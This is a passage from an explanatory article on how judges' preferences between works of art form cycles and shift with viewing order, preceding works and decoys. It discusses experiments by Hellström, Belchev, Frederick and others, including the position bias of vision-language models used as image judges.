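Zhu and colleagues also considered the level of agreement, which rules out this extreme case. Exactly opposite camps of three and two would have an average τ of −0.2, and the designers' averages were all positive. But camps can also agree in part. If three designers rank the images ABCD and two rank them CBAD, both camps put D last but disagree about every pair among A, B and C. The average τ is then 0.4, higher than any figure in the table, and there is still no cycle.

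Even camps with unrelated rankings can produce fewer cycles than chance. Suppose the panel consists of two camps of two and one lone designer, and each camp's ranking on each prompt is unrelated to the others'. Any two camps can outvote the third, so the majority votes are the same as with three random raters. The panel would have a cycle on 17% of prompts, with an average τ of 0.20 and an average majority of 75%. For spatial accuracy, the designers' figures were 15%, 0.18 and 75%. The designers probably didn't divide so neatly, but these figures don't rule it out.

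A better test is which designers agree with each other across many prompts. Members of a camp should agree with one another much more than with outsiders. Zhu and colleagues calculated the agreement between every pair of designers and found one persistent dissenter in each panel. In one panel, the pair that disagreed most included the same person for all five criteria, and in the other, for three of four. That looks more like a lone dissenter than two balanced camps, though five people are too few to settle it.

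Some groups of people have opposing visual tastes. Mather, Aleem and colleagues (2023), in *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity*, asked 106 people to rate computer-generated images with seven levels of symmetry and seven of complexity. About two thirds of the participants fell into two groups, one that most disliked images low in both symmetry and complexity and one that disliked images high in both. Group membership was fairly stable over five rounds of ratings.

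*Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016), a smaller experiment with 30 people, found that some people liked images less as they became more complex, while others liked them more. Average liking peaked at medium complexity, although neither group liked those images most.

Disagreement of this kind doesn't lead to cycles. Take a plain, a medium and an ornate design, and suppose that everyone likes a design less the further it is from their favourite level of ornament. Nobody then ranks the medium design last, so anyone who prefers plain to medium must rank ornate last. If a majority prefers plain to medium, the same majority therefore prefers plain to ornate. Likewise, if a majority prefers ornate to medium, it also prefers ornate to plain. Every possible cycle would break one of these two rules.

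Rankings that fit a single dimension are called single-peaked. The rankings in Condorcet's example cannot all fit one dimension, because each poem comes last for one critic. A group can avoid a cycle even if some members' rankings are not single-peaked. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) report a simulation by Richard Niemi in which a transitive group ranking became more likely as the proportion of single-peaked rankings rose. A low cycle rate could therefore mean that people share a taste, or that their tastes differ along a single dimension.

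### Were the designers themselves consistent?

Zhu and colleagues report no intransitive triads in any designer's answers. The designers would have to be remarkably consistent, because nine criteria, 80 prompts, five designers and four triads per prompt make 14,400 triads. If designers had chosen wrongly on just 1% of pairs, about 140 of the triads should have been intransitive. At the rate for Kattner and Gast's paintings, about 490 would have been.

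The procedure is a more likely explanation for the absence of circular triads than perfect consistency. Designers continued choosing "until their ranking was settled", and Zhu and colleagues don't explain what settled it. If designers could revise their answers to make them consistent, or if the software skipped pairs whose order followed from earlier answers, circular triads would have been unlikely.

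Zhu and colleagues then ranked the images for each designer by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that designer's choices, and used these rankings to look for majority cycles. With one choice per pair, the model orders the images by their number of wins. If a designer's choices among four images contain a cycle, at least two of the images tie, so another rule would be needed to separate them. Whatever the rule, the final ranking contains no cycles. The data can therefore show cycles between designers, but very little about cycles within one designer's taste.

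### What happens in larger crowds?

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked seven datasets of public comparisons between AI models for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option by a majority. All seven had one. In three of the datasets, the models generated images or video.

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public votes on the output of AI models. In its comparisons of eight image generators, the winner beat each rival between 60% and 74% of the time. Three of the others formed a cycle, in which B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% and C beat B 51%. A cycle lower in the order doesn't prevent an overall winner. Even when five people rank options at random, about a third of the sets of four options that contain a cycle still have an overall winner.

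Majorities this thin are weak evidence of a real cycle. A 51% result is two standard errors from a tie only if the pair has about 10,000 votes. The video generators also formed a cycle, but Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair of models in that dataset.

A second set of image generators could be ranked without a cycle, but their win rates violated the strong and moderate forms of stochastic transitivity. PixArt-Sigma beat SDXL-Lightning 60% of the time, and SDXL-Lightning beat SDXL-Turbo 83% of the time, yet PixArt-Sigma beat SDXL-Turbo only 59% of the time. The moderate form requires the last figure to be at least 60%, so the 1-point shortfall could easily be sampling error. The strong form requires at least 83%. Scores can put these three generators in the right order, but Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce the sizes of the majorities.

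These are also preferences between generators, which the public compared on many prompts. One generator might be best at portraits, another at landscapes and a third at lettering. The ranking of the generators then varies from prompt to prompt, as rankings vary among Condorcet's critics, so the generators can form a cycle even if everybody agrees about every image.

### From four images to works of art

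The share of sets that contain a cycle depends on the size of the set, so the designers' 6% to 15% would not apply to a larger exhibition. A cyclic set of four contains one or two circular triads out of four, so the 84 cyclic prompts imply that between 3% and 6% of all triads are circular. At that rate, the majorities of a five-person jury comparing 20 works would contain between 33 and 66 circular triads. The jury would almost certainly have at least one cycle, as one would expect from Liu and colleagues' theorem for a small panel and many works.

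A larger jury might have far fewer circular triads. The pooled choices of Kattner and Gast's 144 participants contained only two among 20 paintings. Group size is the obvious reason, since a single vote decided half of the five-person panel's choices, but it may not be the whole reason because the works and the people were also different. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, distinguish the majority in a sample from the majority in the population it is drawn from. A prize jury may care only about its own majority, but five designers are a poor guide to what designers in general prefer.

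The kind of work probably matters too. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections in a large collection of real rankings had a Condorcet winner, but in some datasets only a few did. The designers compared images made for the same commercial brief, which limits how the images can differ. A novel, a film and a string quartet differ in many more ways, and critics who care about different ones have more room to disagree in a way that makes the group's preferences cyclic. None of these measurements shows how often that happens.

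## Does it matter which work is seen first?

When people see or hear two works one after the other, the order can change which one they prefer. They tend to favour the second of two works they like and the first of two they dislike. These tendencies can cancel out, so an experimenter who checks only whether people favour one position overall may find no effect of order.

### Music and colour patterns

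In 1967 the psychologist S. D. Koh asked listeners to rate recorded music on a nine-step scale from most pleasant to most unpleasant. Koh then played pairs of excerpts with equal average ratings to other listeners, with about six seconds between the two. These listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. If order made no difference, they should have had no preference on average. The pattern appeared with both minute-long vocal excerpts and 15-second piano excerpts.

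In *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, Åke Hellström points out that Koh took no account of differences between listeners. A listener may strongly prefer one of two excerpts that have the same average rating. Hellström therefore measured each participant's liking separately, in two experiments with about 30 people each. He and a colleague later ran larger versions and added a third experiment, in which the works appeared side by side.

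Each experiment used five simple works, either jingles of seven notes or rectangles divided into four blocks of two colours. Everyone compared every work with every other in both orders, at four timings, which made 80 pairs. They could choose either work or say they couldn't decide. Their choices gave each work a liking score from −16 (never chosen) to +16 (always chosen), with an average of zero. The weights in the table show how strongly the liking score of the work in each position affected the choice.

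| | Jingles | Colour patterns in succession | Colour patterns side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 79 | 82 |
| Length of each work or display | about 1 second | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |
| Pause between works | 0.5 to 4 seconds | 0.1 to 2.7 seconds | none |
| Weight of the first (or left) work | 4.20 | 4.68 | 4.93 |
| Weight of the second (or right) work | 5.80 | 5.32 | 5.07 |

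With jingles and successive patterns, the second work had significantly more weight. For two jingles that a person likes equally, at +10 each, the weights imply a difference of (4.20 − 5.80) × 10 = −16 percentage points, or about 58% to 42% in favour of the second. At −10 each, the first has the same advantage. For successive colour patterns, the difference is about 6 points. Averaged over all pairs, the preference for either position was about one point or less in both experiments and could easily have been due to chance.

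The weights of the left and right patterns did not differ significantly, which is a reason to show pictures side by side. But these displays lasted less than a second, and someone who studies two paintings for a minute will look at one and then the other, so order could still matter. It could also matter for poems and music, which people have to read or hear one at a time.

### The sensation-weighting model

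Hellström's explanation is that a person judges each work partly on its merits and partly as if it were a typical one. Her impression is a mixture of the work's value, v, and a reference level, r, which stands for what is typical in that setting. If the first work has weight s₁, her impression of it is s₁v₁ + (1 − s₁)r. Her impression of the second is s₂v₂ + (1 − s₂)r. Her preference for the first over the second is the difference between the two:

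d = k{[s₁v₁ + (1 − s₁)r] − [s₂v₂ + (1 − s₂)r]} + b

Here k sets the units and b is any constant lean towards one position. (The full model allows each position its own reference level.) If both works have the same value v, the formula reduces to

order effect = k(s₁ − s₂)(v − r) + b

A positive result favours the first work. When the second work has more weight, s₁ − s₂ is negative, so the effect favours the second work if both works are above the reference level and the first if both are below it.

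Suppose a reader values poems from 0 to 10, with a reference level of 5, weights of 0.6 for the first poem and 0.8 for the second, k = 1 and b = 0. If both poems are worth 8 to her, her impressions are 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 for the first and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 for the second, so she prefers the second by 0.6. If both are worth 2, her impressions are 3.2 and 2.6, so she prefers the first by 0.6. In both cases, the lower weight on the first poem pulls her impression of it closer to the reference level.

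Forgetting is one possible reason. By the time a reader compares two poems, she may have forgotten some of the first and filled the gap with what poems are usually like. This fits Hellström's smaller experiment with jingles, in which the difference in weight grew as the pause became longer. But in the larger experiments the pause had no significant effect, which counts against simple forgetting. Alternatively, people may start from the work freshest in their minds and ask how it compares with the other, so that the fresher work's qualities count for more.

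The reference level is also hard to determine. Hellström's early estimates placed it below the average work, and he suggested that the grey screen and the rumble of the computer's fan had lowered it. In the larger experiment with successive patterns, the estimate was significantly above the average pattern for one group of participants and slightly below it for the other, for unknown reasons. An experimenter therefore can't safely predict which position will have the advantage in a given pair.

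Hellström suspects that the order of words in a question works the same way. He cites a survey in which university students compared tennis with soccer. When the question named tennis second, 77% found it more exciting, but only 35% did when the question named it first. The effect was reversed for teachers. When the question named male teachers first, 55% found them more empathic than female teachers, but only 12% did when it named them second. The model fits both results if students hold sports in higher regard than average and teachers in lower regard. However, Hellström made that assumption after the fact, and the two questions differed in wording.

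### Why a fixed correction fails

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for order. They added one number, γ, to the formula:

P(first over second) = π₁ / (π₁ + γπ₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strengths of the works seen first and second, and a γ above 1 favors the second. If the works are equally strong, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + γ), however strong they are.

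A single γ can't describe the order effect for the jingles. It has to be about 1.4 for two well-liked jingles, where the first wins 42% of the time, but about 0.7 for two disliked ones, where the first wins 58% of the time. A γ fitted to both kinds of pair is close to 1, which is almost no correction.

Davidson and Beaver noted that γ could vary from pair to pair, and Hellström and his colleague tried two versions in which it changed with liking. Sensation weighting fitted the colour patterns better than either version. With jingles, its advantage over the more flexible version could have been chance (p = 0.15). The evidence that the order effect changes sign is therefore stronger than the evidence that sensation weighting explains the change.

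Showing each pair in both orders works better than a fixed correction. In the sensation-weighting model, the average preference for work i over work j across the two orders is

k × (s₁ + s₂)/2 × (vᵢ − vⱼ)

Both r and b cancel out, so the experimenter doesn't need to know whether people like the works. Two equally good works tie, and otherwise the better one wins.

Averaging the percentages across the two orders slightly understates a preference. Suppose readers prefer poem A to poem B at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, when order has no influence, and coming second doubles a poem's odds. A then wins 89% of the time when it comes second (8 to 1) and 67% when it comes first (2 to 1), for an average of 78%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives exactly 4 to 1. Showing each order to a different half of the readers is also better than showing everyone both, because someone who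 sees the same pair twice may repeat her earlier answer.

### How order can make a circle

A reader who likes three poems equally can still make circular choices if she reads A then B, B then C, and C then A. In the sensation-weighting model, the direction of the circle depends on how much she likes the poems. If the weights are 0.6 for the first poem read and 0.8 for the second, and each poem is worth 8 to her, she always prefers the second, so she chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. If each poem were worth 2, she would always choose the first, and the circle would run the other way.

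Suppose the effect is weaker, and many readers each choose the second poem 60% of the time. Each reader's three answers form a circle 28% of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected from coin tosses. But the majorities form a cycle, with 60% for B over A, 60% for C over B and 60% for A over C. These proportions add up to 1.8, below the limit of 2 for a mixture of consistent rankings, so the result looks just like a Condorcet cycle among readers with different tastes, even though none of them prefers any of the poems.

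A different schedule would hide the bias toward the work read second. If everyone reads A then B, B then C, and A then C, the majorities rank C first, B second and A last. This ranking only reflects the order of reading, but it looks normal, so an experimenter has less reason to check the procedure than if the result were a circle.

Order could account for the cycle among the three poems, in which A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C beats A with probability 0.7. Suppose every reader saw B before A, C before B, and A before C. The odds in favour of the second poem are then 4, 1.5 and 2.33, and their product is 14. If coming second multiplies a poem's odds by the cube root of 14, about 2.41, then without that advantage A would beat B 62% of the time, C would beat B 62% and A would beat C 51%. Bradley-Terry scores fit these adjusted probabilities exactly.

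An advantage of that size would make the second of two equal poems win 71% of the time. Moving a poem from first to second would change its share of the vote by 41 points, compared with 42 points for tennis in Hellström's example and 16 for well-liked jingles. Order could therefore explain the circle, but only if its effect were large. The good fit is not evidence for this explanation, because two differences in score and one order effect can match any three proportions. To test it, the experimenter would have to show every pair in the reverse order. If order were the cause, the circle would then run backwards, with B beating A 59% of the time, C beating B 79% and A beating C 71%.

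### Order across a longer sequence

In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, Kim, Burr and Alais (2019) showed each participant 40 paintings of scenery and still life, drawn at random from a set of 100. Participants rated each painting 20 times, in random order, and gave it higher ratings after a more attractive painting than after a less attractive one. This pull towards the recent past, called serial dependence, was strongest when the two paintings were fairly close in appeal. It occurred whether people saw each painting for one second or a quarter of a second.

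*Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019), the University of Sydney's press release about the study, reports 24 participants and suggests that curators who save their best pieces for last benefit from an accumulating effect. This goes beyond the findings, because the experiment measured the influence of the previous painting in random sequences, not a gradual build-up. That influence was also weaker between paintings that were far apart in appeal, so a masterpiece at the end of a room of minor works might gain little.

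Faces give similar results. In *Love at second sight*, 16 women saw each of 30 faces ten times and judged each time whether it was attractive. They were more likely to judge a face attractive when an attractive face had come just before it (p < 0.001). The effect was about as large as its standard deviation between people, so it was fairly consistent across them, but this doesn't show how much any one face's rating changed. The face two places back also had an influence. The researchers found no corresponding effect of the next face, which the women hadn't yet seen, so an apparent effect would have pointed to a flaw in the analysis.

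Random order rules out the possibility that good works tended to follow good works, but it doesn't show whether the previous work changed how people saw the next one or only how they answered. People may press the same key twice out of habit, or keep each rating near the last one whatever they see. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* addresses this objection by having people adjust an unnumbered bar instead of pressing numbered keys. Serial dependence remained for unfamiliar faces, though the paper concedes that no such experiment can exclude response habits completely. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg provide better evidence in the *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016). They mixed male and female faces and found the effect only between consecutive faces of the same sex. A habit of repeating answers should also have produced the effect between faces of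 different sexes.

Alais, Burr and Carlson (2024), in *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories*, found the same pull in ratings of food. In *Continuous aesthetic judgment of image sequences* (2018), however, ratings of single images were negatively correlated with judgments of the image before. Both tendencies may operate at once. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, describe five experiments by Huang and colleagues in which ratings moved towards the previous rating but away from the perceptual qualities of the previous stimulus. Which effect is stronger could then depend on the works and on how people give their answers.

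Pombo and colleagues also tested whether a person's ratings change more between two rounds when the pictures are shown in a different order than when the order stays the same. They found no such effect with pictures of varied subjects, such as animals, objects, people and scenes. This is reassuring for a mixed collection, but the test isn't sensitive to a small effect of the previous picture. If each rating moved by a tenth of the previous picture's distance from the average, the order would add a variance only one hundredth as large as the variance between the pictures.

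Serial dependence doesn't obviously explain Koh's results. If people only shift their judgement of the second work towards the first, two equal works stay equal and neither gains an advantage. Unequal works would seem closer together. Comparing works side by side should also reduce the influence of whatever came earlier, since a general rise or fall in ratings doesn't change the difference between the two works.

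In contests such as the Queen Elisabeth competition for classical musicians and the Eurovision Song Contest, all the jurors hear the performers in the same order. If playing first is a disadvantage, adding jurors won't remove it, because every juror has the same bias. Drawing the order by lot gives everyone an equal chance of a good position, but it doesn't help the performer who draws a bad one.

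A random draw lets researchers measure the effect of playing order, since the best musicians are no more likely than others to play last, but it takes many contests. With 12 finalists and no order effect, the musician who plays first finishes in place 6.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 places. Over 30 contests, the standard error of that average is about 0.6 places, so a disadvantage of half a place would be indistinguishable from chance. If the organisers choose the order, even a large difference is hard to interpret, because they may have put the strongest acts late.

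### AI models as judges of images

AI models that compare images can depend on position far more than the people in Hellström's experiments did. Zhu and colleagues gave six openly available vision-language models the same graphic design briefs as the designers in their study. They showed each model pairs of images labelled A and B and asked which was better, then swapped the images and asked again. If a model named the same letter both times, it had chosen by position rather than by image.

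| Model | Answer followed position | Agreement with designers when the model chose the same image twice | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87% | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 63% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 61% | 54% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 57% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 55% | 53% |

Agreement here means siding with the majority of the five designers, and overall agreement counts an answer that followed position as half right. (By that rule Kimi's overall figure should be about 52%. The reason for the difference is unclear.)

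A model that picked a letter at random each time would name the same letter twice in half of all pairs, so these rates don't all indicate a preference for one position. Kimi's 87% can only come from a strong preference for one position, at least on many pairs. Gemma's 44% is slightly below the random rate, so much of its inconsistency could come from random choice. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often each model named A and how often B.

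Larger Qwen models were less influenced by an image's position, but overall they agreed with the designers no more often than smaller ones. The small model chose the same image in both orders for fewer than a quarter of pairs, perhaps only the easy ones, while the large model did so for more than half. When their choices were consistent, the small model agreed with the designers more often than the large one did.

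Position bias also depended on the question asked. All six models followed position least when asked for an overall preference between designs with an aesthetic brief, at rates from 28% to 79%. Zhu and colleagues say that abstract criteria such as colour harmony and visual hierarchy produced the most position bias in every model, but in their own figures Gemma and the largest Qwen model followed position most often when judging whether the colours matched the brief.

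Counting inconsistent answers as ties stops position from deciding the result, but it also discards most of some models' answers. When Qwen3-VL-4B judges 100 pairs in both orders, about 22 yield a usable preference. Judging each pair only once gives 100 answers, but doesn't show which would change if the images were swapped.

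## Do the other works on show change which of two is preferred?

People usually find a picture less beautiful after a series of better ones and more beautiful after a series of worse ones, which psychologists call contrast. In assimilation, the opposite effect, people like a work more when it appears with good works and less when it appears with bad ones. Both effects change how much people like a single work, but they don't have to change which of two works people prefer, because liking for both can rise or fall together. Researchers have reversed some people's choices between paintings, but only in a minority of cases and with pairs chosen to be evenly matched.

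### Contrast in paintings, buildings and faces

Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring (2014), in *Beauty in abstract paintings*, asked 50 people to rate 150 abstract paintings from 1 (most beautiful) to 4 (least beautiful). Tastes varied, so the researchers sorted the participants into seven groups by preference. About five weeks later, 42 participants returned and looked repeatedly at the 15 paintings their group had liked best. They then rated 60 paintings that their group had found average, seeing two of the favourites again before each one. In another round, they did the same with the 15 paintings their group had liked least.

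The average paintings were rated more beautiful after the least liked paintings (2.68) than after the favourites (2.84), with lower scores meaning more beautiful. The difference of 0.16 is less than half of 0.37, the standard deviation of the 150 paintings' original average ratings. Six of the seven groups showed this contrast effect, but the seventh showed the opposite, assimilation, and Mallon and colleagues could not find out why.

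Tousignant and Bodner (2014), in *Context effects on beauty ratings of photos*, found a contrast effect in ratings of building photographs. People rated average buildings higher after seeing ugly photographs than after seeing beautiful ones, even when the earlier photographs showed something other than buildings. Asking people to avoid being influenced didn't remove the effect. It faded as they rated more of the average buildings, probably because both groups had by then seen many of the same pictures.

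It isn't clear how similar the pictures have to be for contrast to occur. The thesis *Putting beauty in context* (Tousignant, 2009) reports contrast between classic and modern architecture, but none when the first set was of a completely different type, such as spring landscapes. But a later thesis, *Context Effects on Beauty Ratings of Painted Artworks* (2016), reports contrast between paintings whether their styles were similar or different, whether people saw them together or in succession, and whether they rated two or ten. Tousignant then tried several ways of producing assimilation and got contrast each time, possibly because participants generally saw little similarity between the paintings. Results might differ for works from a single series, since people would see them as belonging together.

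Results for faces are mixed. *Beauty Beyond Compare* (2013) reports contrast in both directions, with moderately unattractive faces seeming worse after moderately attractive ones, and the attractive ones seeming better after the unattractive ones. But Penn Today's *Penn study sees changing faces of beauty* (2015) describes earlier research as contradictory, because attractive faces made neighbouring faces seem more attractive in some studies and less attractive in others.

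One reason may be that people's previous answers affect their next one. Kramer and Pustelnik separated the effect of the previous face from that of the previous answer by showing a face without asking for a rating, then asking for a rating of the next face. That rating moved away from the attractiveness of the first face. Participants in Mallon and colleagues' study also didn't rate the paintings they saw beforehand, whereas the participants who showed serial dependence in Kim and colleagues' study rated every painting. Alais and colleagues' results with male and female faces show that a habit of repeating answers can't be the whole explanation. The length of exposure may matter too, because a long run of beautiful paintings could raise a viewer's standard more than a single painting in a random sequence does.

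### From ratings to choices

Mallon and colleagues offer two explanations for contrast. The first is visual adaptation, in which the eye responds differently to a painting after seeing many bright, colourful ones. The second is a criterion shift, in which the painting looks the same but the viewer becomes stricter about what deserves a 2.

A stricter standard applies to every painting, so it can't reverse a choice between two that hang side by side. Adaptation could reverse the choice if it affects one painting more than the other. For example, if colourful paintings make further colour less striking, a colourful work might lose more of its appeal than a grey one.

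The surrounding works can also change the size of a preference. Zellner, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *Increased hedonic differences despite increases in hedonic range*, found that after viewing disliked paintings, people rated the test paintings higher and had stronger preferences between them. Contrast with better works weakens preferences. Suppose readers prefer one poem to another 60% of the time, and seeing worse poems first widens the difference in the two poems' Bradley-Terry scores by half. The preference rises to 65%, but readers still prefer the same poem.

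The other works on show can reverse a preference if they change what people consider ideal. Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, used schematic faces that differed in the gap between the eyes and the width of the nose. Changing the range of faces reversed how people ranked some of them for pleasantness. Wedell and Pettibone explain this by saying that people's ideal moves towards the average of the faces they have been seeing.

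For example, suppose a viewer's ideal eye gap is 4.5 units. She prefers a face with a gap of 4 to one with a gap of 6, because 4 is closer to her ideal. After a series of wide-eyed faces, her ideal moves to 5.5, and she prefers the face with a gap of 6. Her preference reverses when the ideal passes 5, the midpoint between the two faces. If both faces had gaps above 6, the same shift would not change which one she prefers. The ornament of a building or the brightness of a painting might work the same way, but schematic faces are much simpler than either.

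### Reversing a choice between two paintings

Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018), in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, tried to change which of two paintings a person preferred by varying the other paintings shown with each one. They started with 240 abstract paintings, some of which they found by searching for "ugly paintings", and used pilot ratings to select sets of low, average and high beauty. They then picked pairs of average paintings in which pilot participants preferred each painting almost equally often.

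In the main experiments, a participant chose the more beautiful of two average paintings. She then made six more choices in random order:

- Two were between the painting she had chosen and a high-beauty painting, to make her first choice look worse.
- Two were between the painting she had rejected and a low-beauty painting, to make it look better.
- Two were between high-beauty and low-beauty paintings.

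Finally, she chose between the original pair again, with the sides swapped. Each of the two paintings had appeared twice in between, so greater familiarity with one can't explain a change. In control blocks, the six intervening choices involved a different pair of average paintings. The instructions told people to follow their feelings at that moment and not to feel pressure to repeat or change an answer.

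The first experiment had 320 participants, who each completed one reversal block and one control block. The second had 384, who each completed two blocks of the same kind. In the statistical model that accounts for this difference in design, people reversed their choice 16.6% of the time after reversal blocks and 9.5% after control blocks, a gap of 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 11.6). In another model, which accounts for how people made the intervening choices, the gap is only 4.4 points (0.0 to 8.2). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

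Four of the six intervening choices involved one of the original paintings. The reversal effect was about 15 points larger among people who chose as the experimenters intended in at least three of these four than among those who did so in at most one. Belchev and colleagues conclude that people had to make the intended choices, not just see the paintings. This makes sense if contrast depends on the viewer's own taste. Someone who finds a painting ugly when it was meant to look beautiful will like her first choice more when she compares the two, which is the opposite of what the experimenters wanted.

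But selection could produce some of the same pattern. A person who loves the painting she chose first will tend to prefer it even to the high-beauty one, and to choose it again at the end. The intervening choices in a reversal block therefore reflect how firm the original preference was, much more than those in a control block, which involve other paintings. This problem doesn't affect the overall difference between the two kinds of block, since the experimenters decided who saw which.

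At the end of most sessions, Belchev and colleagues asked people which painting they had chosen first. Those who answered wrongly had reversed their choice 68.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for those who answered correctly. One explanation is that people who remember an answer feel some pressure to repeat it. If so, repeating a pair within a few minutes makes preferences look more stable than they are.

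People misremembered their first choice in 17% of reversal blocks and 8% of control blocks. If 68.9% of those who misremember reverse their choice and 6.0% of the rest do, the reversal rates should be about 17% and 11%, close to the actual ones. The intervening choices may therefore have caused reversals largely by making people forget what they had chosen. But the memory test came after the second choice, so the reversals may instead have caused the false memories. Someone who had changed her mind might assume that she had preferred her latest choice all along. Asking people to recall their first choice before they make the second would help to distinguish these explanations.

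### Decoys

A decoy is a third option that changes how people choose between two others. Suppose a jury marks two posters for colour and lettering. Poster M is stronger on colour and poster N on lettering. Adding any one of the three posters below would make the jury more likely to choose M over N.

| Poster | Colour | Lettering | How it could help M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60 | 40 | |
| N | 40 | 60 | |
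| Attraction decoy | 55 | 35 | It is worse than M on both counts but not worse than N on both, so M looks better by comparison |
| Compromise decoy | 80 | 20 | It makes M the middle option |
| Similarity decoy | 39 | 61 | It is almost the same as N and takes votes from it |

The similarity effect is the problem of the red and blue buses again, and Tversky's elimination by aspects can explain it. The attraction effect is harder to explain, because M's share of the vote rises when the jury has more posters to choose from. In elimination by aspects, as in Luce's model, adding an option can never increase another option's share.

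Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect in 1982, and dozens of studies have since reported it for products, job candidates and other options. Most of these studies gave each option two numbers, as in the table. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin tested the effect when people could see or taste the options instead. In several experiments, they showed the same attribute to some people as a number and to others as a picture.

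| Choice | Share choosing the target, without and with the decoy: attribute shown as a number | The same: attribute shown as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | 14% to 28% | 24% to 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 21% to 37% | 34% to 35% |
| Televisions | 33% to 57% | 53% to 35% |

The picture for each gamble was a disc with a shaded sector, much like the ones Tversky used, and the picture for each television was a photograph showing its image quality. The fall from 53% to 35% could have been chance (p = 0.07), and it didn't appear in a replication with about 4,000 web users. The numerical version again produced the attraction effect.

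Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies with more natural options, including fruit, drinks, apartment views and films. In one, people chose between *Grease* and *Speed*, with or without an inferior sequel to one of them. Adding *Grease 2* lowered the share choosing *Grease* from 44% to 36%, and adding *Speed 2* lowered the share choosing *Speed* from 56% to 48%. Neither change was significant, and some people chose the sequels.

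None of the 19 studies showed a significant attraction effect. Among people who chose one of the two original options, the target's share fell by about 3 points on average. If everyone who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the target, the decoys made almost no difference. The only significant change was in the opposite direction. Adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share choosing another spring water from 70% to 52%, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. A bad work could conceivably harm a good one by the same artist in this way, which would be a form of assimilation.

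Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. That is more than the four or five expected by chance at a 5% false alarm rate, so the effect probably exists, but the conditions that produce it are uncommon.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that several things can hide the effect. People may already have strong preferences between the two main options, or may differ too much in which they prefer. They may not notice that the decoy is inferior. The decoy may be so bad that it puts them off, or good enough that they choose it. Some of the natural options seem open to these objections, such as the jelly beans that tasted of dirt or earwax. The objections are less convincing for the gambles, because people rarely chose the decoy in either version and estimated the chances accurately from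 the discs.

Critics of Frederick and colleagues may be right about why many of the studies failed to find a decoy effect, but the conditions they blame are common in art. Tastes differ, people often have strong preferences, and few works are plainly worse than another in every respect. If the effect needs viewers who are nearly indifferent between two works and a third work that is obviously inferior, it would rarely occur in a gallery.

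Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, used film posters to try to address the main objections. They arranged sets of three so that the viewer was indifferent between the two main films and clearly liked the decoy less. They judged similarity by genre and subject, and used each main film as the target in turn. The decoys had no effect.

Pictures don't always prevent the attraction effect, however. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes quantitative visual attributes from qualitative ones. A painting's size is quantitative and can be compared at a glance, while its subject, such as a portrait or a landscape, is qualitative. *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* (Rath and Marupudi, 2025) describes the results with perceptual options as inconsistent. Eleven studies found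 a stronger attraction effect when products were side by side than when they were one above another, according to the American Marketing Association's *Horizontal Product Displays Make the "Decoy Effect" More Powerful*.

In a pairwise comparison, people can't choose a third work, so the decoy experiments apply most directly to juries and shoppers who see several works at once. A work from an earlier pair might still act as a decoy if people remember it, but these experiments didn't test that.

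### Are clear preferences safe?

Contrast effects in ratings of paintings and photographs are well supported, although they don't occur in every group. There is less evidence that contrast can reverse a choice between two works of art, and most of it comes from Belchev and colleagues. Most of the evidence from films and other natural options is against decoy effects.

The ratings suggest that contrast could reverse only fairly close preferences. Suppose one of the paintings Mallon and colleagues used follows beautiful works and another follows ugly ones, shifting the difference between their ratings by 0.16. If the paintings' average ratings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.37, about 24% of pairs differ by less than 0.16. The shift would favour the lower-rated painting in half of those pairs, so it would reverse the order of about one pair in eight overall. If both paintings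 followed the same works, most of the shift would cancel out.

Two other studies found that context matters less when the options differ greatly. In *Attractiveness difference magnitude affected by context, range, and categorization*, people judged how much more attractive one face was than another. Context affected these judgments, but not when the researchers increased the difference between the attractive and unattractive faces. Farmer and colleagues (2016) found that the attraction effect disappeared when options had very different expected values.

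Belchev and colleagues used only pairs of average paintings, so they didn't test whether a clear preference would survive a change of context. In their pilot study, people chose a high-beauty painting over an average one 91% of the time. The reversal blocks multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.9. If context divided the odds of choosing the high-beauty painting by the same factor, people would still choose it 84% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because an effect on repeated choices may not apply to first choices.

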